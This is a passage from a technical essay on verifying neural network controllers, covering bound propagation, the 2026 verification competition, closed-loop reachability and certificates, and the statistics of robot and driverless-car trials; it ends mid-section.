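Bound propagation applies the linear relaxation to a whole network. The usual version works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, multiplies through by the weights, and repeats this for each earlier layer until the bound is a linear formula in the inputs. This formula is easy to maximize over a box of inputs, because each input can be set to one end of its range. Constructing the lines requires limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, which the verifier finds by running the same procedure with that unit as the output.

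For units with a negative weight, the verifier needs a line that never lies above the ReLU, and any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. For the output $\text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\alpha = 1$ gives an upper bound of 3, while $\alpha = 0$ gives 2, which is exact. Since every choice gives a valid bound, a verifier can adjust the slopes step by step to tighten it, and a poor choice only makes it looser. These slopes are the α in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues explain to control engineers in their tutorial. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

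### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification requires $y$ to be at most 2.5. The relaxation's bound of 3 is too loose to prove this, so the verifier splits the problem on the first unit. If $a+b$ is negative, that unit outputs 0, and relaxing the other one gives $y \le (a-b)/2 + 1 \le 2$. This case is finished. If $a+b$ is positive, the bound is

$$y \le (a+b) + \frac{a-b}{2} + 1 \le 3$$

which is still too high. The verifier then splits only this case on the second unit, and gets a maximum of 2 on both sides. It has proved the property with three final cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of undecided units, closing a case early can save an enormous number of others.

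A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Splitting the range of $a$ at 0 lowers the overall bound from 3 to 2.67, because the lines fit the ReLUs more closely over shorter ranges. Input splitting works well with a few inputs but poorly with thousands of pixels, where halving one pixel's range hardly changes the bound. For splits on units, α,β-CROWN uses adjustable weights, the β in its name, to include the condition that defines each case, such as $a+b \le 0$, in the bound.

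A typical run begins with a quick search for a counterexample, since a single bad input disproves the property. If the search finds none, the verifier tries bound propagation alone. If that doesn't prove the property, it splits the problem into cases until it has proved them all, found a counterexample, or run out of time and left the property undecided.

### Why the worst case is so hard

Having $n$ undecided units can produce up to $2^n$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

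The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take variables $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ that should each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". Finding values that satisfy every clause is a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. One ReLU can check this clause, since

$$\text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$$

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Two more ReLUs per variable can enforce the values 0 and 1, because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive between them. Add up the outputs of the clause checks, and separately those of the variable checks. Some input makes both sums zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

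The other half of the proof shows that a violation is easy to confirm. Once we know which units are on, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and trained networks are often much easier. Reluplex took advantage of this by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems, so that a ReLU's output could temporarily differ from the value its input requires. It then corrected these mismatches one at a time, and split a unit into cases only if repeated corrections failed.

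### ACAS Xu, from days to minutes

Reluplex's main test was the collision-avoidance prototype with 45 networks. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Another was that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower.

The same ten properties are still a standard benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition applied four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, and allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks. Three tools completed all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. At least 35 of the counterexamples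 should be for the distant-intruder property, which had already failed for 35 networks in the Reluplex study.

Many of the proofs relied on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

These results describe the scores that a network gives to its advisories. Determining whether two aircraft that follow the advisories stay apart requires analyzing the closed loop.

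### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each about one network and one property. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, so the maximum total was 2,400. The table lists the top four of the thirteen tools and two others with unusual methods.

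| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the advanced methods matter mainly for proving that a property holds. Vibecheck came a close second, and its two developers created it in about two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

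Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The count of wrong answers therefore leaves out any false proof that no other tool refutes. A tool called Agate had the most wrong answers, 955, which its author blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The penalty for wrong answers is also limited. A benchmark score can't fall below zero, so a tool that makes many mistakes on one benchmark loses no more than 100 of its 2,400 possible points.

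A tool can have no known errors even if its method doesn't prove its results. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found violates it. Its developer says that this is not a proof. SobolBox reported 115 of the ACAS Xu properties as true, and the organisers found no error among them. It was probably right each time, but an evaluator who needs a guarantee has to look at a tool's method as well as its score.

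### Parameters are a poor measure of difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it allowed changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The weights are the same in every question, but the input set varies. If only one number can change, the inputs form a line segment, and a verifier can follow the network's output from one end to the other. If all 150,528 can change, small errors in the relaxation of each unit can add up across the whole picture.

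The two-input network behaves the same way. If $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $b$ between −0.4 and 0.4, then $a+b$ and $a-b$ are always positive, so both units are on, the output is exactly $2a$, and one pass gives the true maximum. The work required also depends on the property being checked. Over the original inputs, one pass proves that the output is at most 3, but proving that it is at most 2.5 requires splitting. A bound of 1.9 is false, and the single input $a = 1$, $b = 0$ disproves it because the output there is 2.

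The competition results are consistent with this. One benchmark used networks of up to 68 million parameters that generate a camera picture of a vehicle and then estimate its distance. These networks have only five inputs, and the two best tools settled 20 of 21 questions. On classifiers for small colour pictures, which have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 inputs, the best tool settled a smaller share, 160 of 200, though the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest questions.

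Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard their properties are to prove. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more units that can be either on or off. This doesn't change whether a property is true, but proving it takes longer.

Transformers, the design behind vision-language-action models, are also harder to bound because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on products are loose. If $x$ and $y$ each lie between −1 and 1, one of the standard linear bounds is $xy \le 1 - x + y$. At $x = y = 0$ it allows a value of 1, although the product is 0. One benchmark on vision transformers therefore uses two small networks, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas OpenVLA has about 100,000 times as many. The benchmark also replaces one standard component with a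 simpler one. Its networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the proofs concern changes of 1/255 in each pixel value.

Verification tools can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained to be verifiable. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 pictures each and up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or about 5%.

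| Classifier, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 | Correct on unchanged pictures | Proved correct for all changes | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The verifier timed out on some answers, so its results don't show which network is more robust. It proved fewer of the wider network's answers, but if every undecided answer were safe, the totals would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the other. The competition then used 60 questions about these classifiers, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool settled 38.

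### Once round the loop, and again

In a closed loop, the verifier has to follow the state through many time steps, and small overestimates can grow quickly. Suppose a state $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The state halves at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. A careless analysis first bounds $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds this range to the range of $x$, which gives a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. Repeating this for ten steps gives a range of about ±58. Each bound is valid, but the range grows because the analysis ignores that $u$ moves the state toward zero.

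As with the two ReLUs, the remedy is to write each later state as a linear formula in the starting state, so that $x - 0.5x$ becomes $0.5x$. Some growth, called the wrapping effect, can remain because of the shape the analysis uses to store the set of states. For example, if a square of states turns by 45° at each step and the analysis stores only an upright box around it, the box has to be $\sqrt{2}$ times wider each time. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

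*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies bound propagation to the controller and plant together. Its program, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's equations between flat surfaces, as a relaxation encloses a ReLU between lines, and joins the time steps into one calculation. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or split a unit of the controller. In two tests with the same number of splits, splitting states along the way gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

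They compared six tools on the 12 instances of ARCH-COMP 2025, the standard benchmark for neural controllers in closed loop. Each instance specifies a plant, a trained controller, a set of starting states, and goals to reach or regions to avoid. CLIPPER solved ten instances, the older tool CORA solved eight, immrax solved seven, and the other three tools solved four each. Four of the 12 specifications appeared to be false when the researchers sampled runs, and "solving" these meant only computing a reachable set. CLIPPER therefore proved six of the eight specifications that seem to hold.

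The controllers are small. In the table, the numbers of weights and biases follow from the published layouts.

| Instance | State variables | Weights and biases | CLIPPER | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | about 1,800 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | about 3,500 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | about 9,000 | 3.5 s | unsolved |
| Airplane (specification false) | 12 | about 13,500 | 14.6 s | unsolved |
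| Quadrotor | 12 | about 9,300 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | about 67,600 | unsolved | unsolved |

No tool solved the last two. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within 50 steps, from starting positions and velocities that can each vary by 0.4 either way. Its controller has fewer parameters than the airplane's, for which CLIPPER computed a reachable set in 15 seconds. But the airplane ran for only 20 steps, and its set didn't have to be tight enough to prove anything. The docking problem has only four state variables and a linear plant, so it isn't hard for the usual reasons, although its controller is by far the largest. (These are versions in which time moves in steps. Akinwande and colleagues caution that a tool's results on the original continuous-time problems don't carry over automatically.)

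CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and two navigation problems, probably because of the wrapping effect. In these problems, the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA uses shapes that can rotate with the set, while CLIPPER reports its sets as upright boxes.

CLIPPER never split a controller unit in these runs. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 units were undecided in the first pass, and most of the looseness came from the plant's equations. For controllers this small, better verifiers that analyze only the network would help very little.

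Error bounds are harder to prove for camera-based control. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* studied a car that must brake for a stopped obstacle, with an image generator in place of the camera. It divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and one configuration left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown unsafe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of those could have been settled without analysing the network, because drag in the plant model stops the car in time even if the controller never brakes. The other 2,752 cells are still unresolved, although the new experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

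### Certificates that cover all later times

A reachable-set calculation covers a fixed number of steps. A certificate can cover all later times by checking one step from every state in a region. The best known is a Lyapunov function, a number $V(x)$ that measures how far the state is from its target $x^*$, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. If $g$ is one step of the closed loop, the conditions are

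$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for every other } x$$

For the loop that halves its state, $V(x) = x^2$ meets these conditions, because its value after one step is $0.25x^2$. With continuous functions on a suitable region, the conditions guarantee that the state approaches the target. The verifier never has to follow a long run, so overestimates don't build up.

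The guarantee can cover a smaller region than the one the verifier checked. Let $V = x^2 + 4y^2$, and suppose a verifier has checked that $V$ decreases at each step for all $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0) lowers $V$ from 4 to 2.25, so it satisfies the condition, but it leaves the box for states the verifier hasn't checked. The guarantee therefore holds only for starts with $V \le 1$. A run that starts there can never leave the box, because $V$ keeps decreasing and every state outside the box has $V$ above 1.

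Requiring $V$ to decrease everywhere in the box is often too strict, so Li and colleagues recommend checking that, at each point in the box, either $V(x)$ is above the chosen level or $V$ decreases at the next step. Close to the target, the decrease becomes too small for a verifier to confirm, so engineers allow a small tolerance there. The proof then shows that the state gets near the target, and they need a separate argument to show that it converges to the target.

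A barrier function proves safety without requiring the state to settle anywhere. It is a function $B$ with three properties:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(g(x)) \le 0$ after one step.

A run that starts with $B$ at or below zero then stays there and never becomes unsafe. Finding $B$ is the difficult part. For the taxiing aircraft and Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, a useful barrier has to allow less distance from the centreline when the aircraft is pointing away from it. The obvious choice, $B = |p| - 1.5$, where $p$ is the distance from the centreline, ignores heading and fails the third condition. An aircraft 1.4 m out with its nose pointing 10° outward moves another 0.87 m in one second at 5 m/s and crosses the limit.

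Researchers often train a second network to serve as $V$ or $B$, then use a verifier to check whether it meets the conditions. This is safe even if training goes wrong, because a bad certificate fails the check. VNN-COMP included 12 safety certificates of this type for plants with two to six state variables, and the three best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six. The benchmark pairs a certificate from initial training with a fine-tuned one for the same task, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning repaired the bad ones. A failed certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, since a different function might work.

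### From the proof to the machine

Proofs need a property in mathematical form, and nobody can write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a formula over pixels. Most proofs about images are therefore local, meaning they show that the answer stays right for every image close to a given one. The range of images covered can be tiny. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movements in a room, such as 0.01 mm forwards or 0.00025° of rotation, and a passing footstep would probably move a robot's camera further. With picture generators or perception contracts, evaluators can instead state properties in terms of distances and angles, which an engineer can judge, but they still have to check the generator or contract against the real camera.

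The plant's equations may also be wrong. One of the ARCH-COMP problems that CLIPPER proved is a cart on a spring, which the comparison updates in one-second steps. Without friction or control, a real cart keeps swinging by the same amount, but under the stepped equations its swing grows by about 41% every second. The proof therefore applies to a system that behaves noticeably differently from a real cart. A VNN-COMP benchmark on the stability of a small drone replaces the drone's equations with a trained network, which makes the problem easier for verifiers.

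Engineers can account for model error by adding a disturbance to the model, large enough to cover every error they have measured, and proving the property for all values of the disturbance. The proof holds for model errors up to that size. However, larger disturbances make the reachable sets grow faster, and most ARCH-COMP instances include no disturbance. The unicycle instance allows an error of 0.0001 in its acceleration.

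Rounding causes a smaller gap, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact real numbers, while the vehicle's computer rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits on the inputs, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used against a tool that reported a proof.

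The practical solution to rounding error is to prove a tighter bound than the specification requires. If a steering error must stay below 2° and the proof gives 1.9°, rounding would have to add at least 0.1° to break the limit. PyRAT's developers also say its analysis accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers have bugs of their own, as the table of wrong answers shows. VNN-COMP tests for these bugs with problems whose answers are known in advance, including 50 logic formulas with a solution and 50 without, and with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. I think it should come sooner, because a tool written largely by an AI assistant is now in second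 place, and checked proofs would let an evaluator trust the tool's answers without trusting its code.

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. One method includes the computed bounds in the training objective, which favours weights that give tight bounds. This can greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary classifiers reach more than 95% on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in Kaulen's timeout table. The standard-width verifiable network in that table reaches 83.5%, and a similar one trained for changes of up to 8/255 reaches 57.2%, with proofs for only 35.5% of the pictures. Stable answers do not make a car safe if it misreads two ordinary pictures in five. For a machine with a camera, it may be better to keep the accurate perception network, prove properties of a small controller behind it, and measure the perception errors in trials.

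## What error bounds can trials support?

A trial is one run of the controller with a clear pass or fail, in conditions drawn at random from its intended use. Suppose a delivery robot makes $n$ independent runs and none of them fails. If its true failure probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

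$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. 300 runs without a failure therefore support a limit of 3/300, or 1%. The formula does not depend on the network, so the limit is the same for 13,000 parameters as for 7 billion.

A clean record can still be luck. If 20 companies each test a controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs, about one of them will see 300 clean runs. Tolerating a few failures is possible, but takes more runs for the same 1% limit:

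| Failures allowed | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 if one run fails will accept a controller with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Road deaths and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support an upper limit equal to the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on about 96 deaths. Showing that the car is 20% better than human drivers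 would take about 11 billion miles.

The target is harder to meet in aviation, where authorities usually interpret the rule on catastrophic failures in airliners as a limit of one per billion flight hours. Trials would need three billion hours without such a failure, and 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 820 years to complete them. Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and it applies equally to neural networks. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs in simulation, but the result then depends on the simulator and on the assumed frequency of each disturbance.

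### When the number of parameters matters

For a network tested on $n$ independent cases that played no part in its training, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and the true error rate. With 95% confidence,

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 independent cases, the limit is 1.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. If the cases are near-identical frames from 100 drives, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the limit is closer to 14 points.

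The formula doesn't apply directly to the error rate on the training examples, because training chose the network to fit them. One safe approach is to use a bound that holds at once for every network that training could have chosen. With $M$ possible networks, the 2 in the formula becomes $2M$. An ACAS Xu network, one of the smallest in this field, has 13,305 parameters, and if the computer stores each in 32 bits, $M$ is $2^{425{,}760}$. With 10,000 examples, the limit on the gap is then 384 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Getting back to 1.4 points would take about 800 million examples.

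Other classical bounds replace $M$ with subtler measures of what a family of networks can fit, but they fail in the same way when parameters far outnumber examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed why in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016). They trained standard image classifiers on random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. A perfect training score from such a network therefore doesn't show that it will do well on new images.

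PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting networks. The developer chooses a probability distribution over controllers, $P_0$, before training. Training shifts it to a new distribution $P$, and the robot uses a controller drawn at random from $P$. With 95% confidence,

$$\text{true cost} \le \text{training cost} + \sqrt{\frac{KL(P, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/0.05)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training environments, costs run from 0 to 1, and $KL$ measures how far training moved the distribution. With 1,000 environments, a $KL$ of 20 and a training cost of 8%, the limit is about 20%. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) developed this approach for robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*. It helps when environments are scarce, because the developer can use all of them for training and still get a bound. For a finished controller, a held-out test is simpler and usually gives a tighter one.

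### Three successes in ten runs

Real robots are slow to test, so many published results come from ten or twenty runs. With a measured success rate $\hat{p}$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten runs give an interval from 11% to 60%. (Wilson's formula is an approximation. A method that guarantees at least 95% gives 7% to 65%.)

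*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured how much scores from ten-run tests vary. Cowling trained several models to pick up a green ball with a low-cost robot arm and put it in a basket, and scored 1,340 runs. Twelve times, he tested a trained network twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. On average, the two scores differed by two successes out of ten. A third of the arrangements changed from success to failure or back, close to the number expected if every run were an independent draw. He estimates that two networks tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The study covers one task with one arm and one operator, but the same statistics apply to ten runs of any robot.

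Ten runs per task are still common. *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares five controllers for a humanoid robot on six household and industrial tasks, with ten runs per task. Its own controller averaged 68.3% and the best competitor 53.3%, but the main table has no intervals. The scores give credit for partly finished tasks. If each run had been scored only as a success or a failure, the uncertainty on the 15-point difference would be about 17 points either way. Partial credit makes the uncertainty smaller, so the improvement may be real, but a reader can't tell from the averages. The robot test by Huang and colleagues uses five scenes of the familiar kind per task and runs each controller once in each scene, so even a perfect five out of five has a Wilson interval from 57% to 100%.

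Scoring mistakes also limit the error bounds that trials can support. Cowling compared his score sheet with the recordings and found that 16 of the 473 runs he had marked as successes were failures. Some of these mistakes came from results entered in the wrong row. An error rate of 3% hardly affects a comparison between 30% and 70%, but it would invalidate a claim that a robot fails in less than 1% of runs.

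### Larger tests and early stopping

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether it helps to train a robot model on many tasks before specialising it. The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them for single tasks such as slicing an apple, and compared them with networks trained only on that task. They ran each controller 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 times in simulation. They report 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated runs in total.

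The design removed several sources of bias:

- The person running the robot didn't know which controller was active.
- All the controllers faced one starting arrangement, in random order, before the next arrangement, so a change in the daylight affected them about equally.
- An image of the intended arrangement, laid over the live camera picture, helped the operator put each object in the right place.
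- Other staff checked about 27% of the score sheets, and disagreed with 2.3% of the success ratings.

Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was clearly better than the single-task model on three of 16 simulated tasks from the training mixture. Under distribution shift, with changed lighting, textures and camera positions, it was clearly better on ten. A test under normal conditions alone would therefore have missed most of the advantage of broad training.

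Even with 50 runs, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Their own intervals cover only particular trained networks and leave out variation between training runs, which can be large. Four of Cowling's networks, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different random seeds, scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. The success rates also depend on the difficulty of the tasks, which the team set with the aim of about 50% success. This is good for comparing controllers but doesn't estimate how often a robot would succeed in a home kitchen.

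Testers can save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. If two controllers are equally good and the tester checks for a difference at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first "significant" result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test that allows a check after every pair of runs. It works like a series of bets on the new controller. The tester starts with evidence $X = 1$, runs the old and the new controller once each, scores both runs between 0 and 1, and updates

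$$X \leftarrow X\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

where $\xi$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The tester may change $\xi$ as results come in, but must set it before seeing the next pair. With $\xi = 0.5$, each pair in which only the new controller succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. If the new controller is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new controller better, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Eight wins without a loss are enough.

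Snyder and colleagues replayed the recorded results from five difficult simulated tasks and five difficult real ones in the Toyota study. The table gives the total number of runs each method needed.

| Method | Simulated runs | Real runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| Best sequential test, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| New test, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
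| Older sequential method (WSR), partial credit | 604 | 260 |

Early stopping saved 36% of the simulated runs and 25% of the real ones, and partial credit raised the savings to 70% and 43%. The older method did slightly better than the new one on the real tasks. The new method's advantage was clearest on other data with continuous scores.

Partial credit also measures progress through a task rather than complete success. On the apple-slicing task, partial-credit scores showed a difference between the two controllers after 29 runs each, while no method found a difference in complete successes within 50. A robot that gets further through the task before it drops the knife is not necessarily safer.

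The 5% limits only the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. One of the paper's theorems presents it as the chance that a declared improvement is false, but the proof doesn't show that. Suppose developers try 1,000 changes, of which 100 help, and the test detects 80 of those. If 5% of the 900 useless changes also pass, 45 of the 125 declared improvements, or 36%, are false.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

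Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator's success rate can be 20 or 30 points off. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to measure that error and subtract it. They run the controller in $n$ real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, and then in $N$ further simulated scenes. If $Y$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one, the simplest form of the estimate is

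$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the robot succeeds in 50% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 60 paired scenes, it succeeds in 72% of the real runs and 52% of the simulated ones. Adding this 20-point difference as a correction to the 50% gives an estimate of 70%. If the simulator always underestimates success by 20 points, the simulated success rate falls by 20 points and the correction rises by 20 points, so the bias cancels.

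With many simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the correction and depends on how much $Y - f$ varies from scene to scene. If the real robot succeeds 70% of the time, $Y$ has a variance of 0.21. If the simulator has the right average and predicts the correct outcome in 90% of scenes, $Y - f$ has a variance of 0.10, and the interval is about 30% narrower than with real trials alone. If the simulator's outcomes have the right average but are unrelated to the real ones, the variance is 0.42 and the simulation makes the estimate worse.

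Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern on a real robot arm that picked up toy food and kitchen items. For one controller, scores in the paired scenes had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points and reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, π0's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. Adding simulated runs beyond the first few hundred to few thousand hardly helped.

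The bias cancels only if the extra scenes come from the same source as the paired ones. In these experiments, the real objects came from a set of about 120, while most of the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, such as plates, but the correction will still be the wrong size if the simulator underestimates the controller's success with toy tomatoes and overestimates it with the collection's bottles. *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026) applies the same correction to scenes reconstructed with 3D Gaussian splatting, and its guarantee also requires all the scenes to come from one distribution.

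This method works much better for average success rates than for rare failures. If the real robot drops a glass once in 1,000 runs and the simulator never reproduces the drop, there is a 94% chance that 60 paired runs will include no drops.

### An interval from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into a margin for its next estimate. The tester collects $n$ cases that played no part in training, computes the size of the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin $q$ is the error in position

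$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new case is the estimate plus or minus $q$, and

$$P(\text{estimate} - q \le \text{true value} \le \text{estimate} + q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 test pictures from the taxiing aircraft and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k = 95$. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 m and the network puts the aircraft 1.0 m from the centreline, the interval runs from 0.4 m to 1.6 m. For a network of any size or design, if the new picture comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

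The 95% is an average over pictures. If 90% of pictures are bright and the interval is right for 99% of them, it can be right for only 60% of the dark ones and still reach 95% overall. Computing a separate margin for dark pictures solves this if there are enough of them.

An interval for one picture also doesn't cover a whole run. At ten pictures a second, a 100-second run has 1,000 intervals, and about 50 will miss. The tester can instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and apply the formula to those errors. The 95th smallest then bounds the error at every moment of a new run with 95% probability. This bound could serve as the error limit in a perception contract, as long as the old and new runs use the same controller.

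### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are the largest trial so far of whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analysed the taxis' crash record in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), which covers all of Waymo's driving without a person behind the wheel up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and the human baseline from police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

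Crashes between vehicles at junctions showed the largest improvement. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such crashes with a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag opened (95% interval 76% to 98%). They also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo, but there were too few data to detect a moderate increase in the rarer types.

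By September 2025 Waymo had reached 127 million miles. This is still too little to compare death rates. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, people would cause about 1.4 deaths in that distance, and would have a 25% chance of causing none. (People have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles.)

Critics have raised several objections to the comparison:

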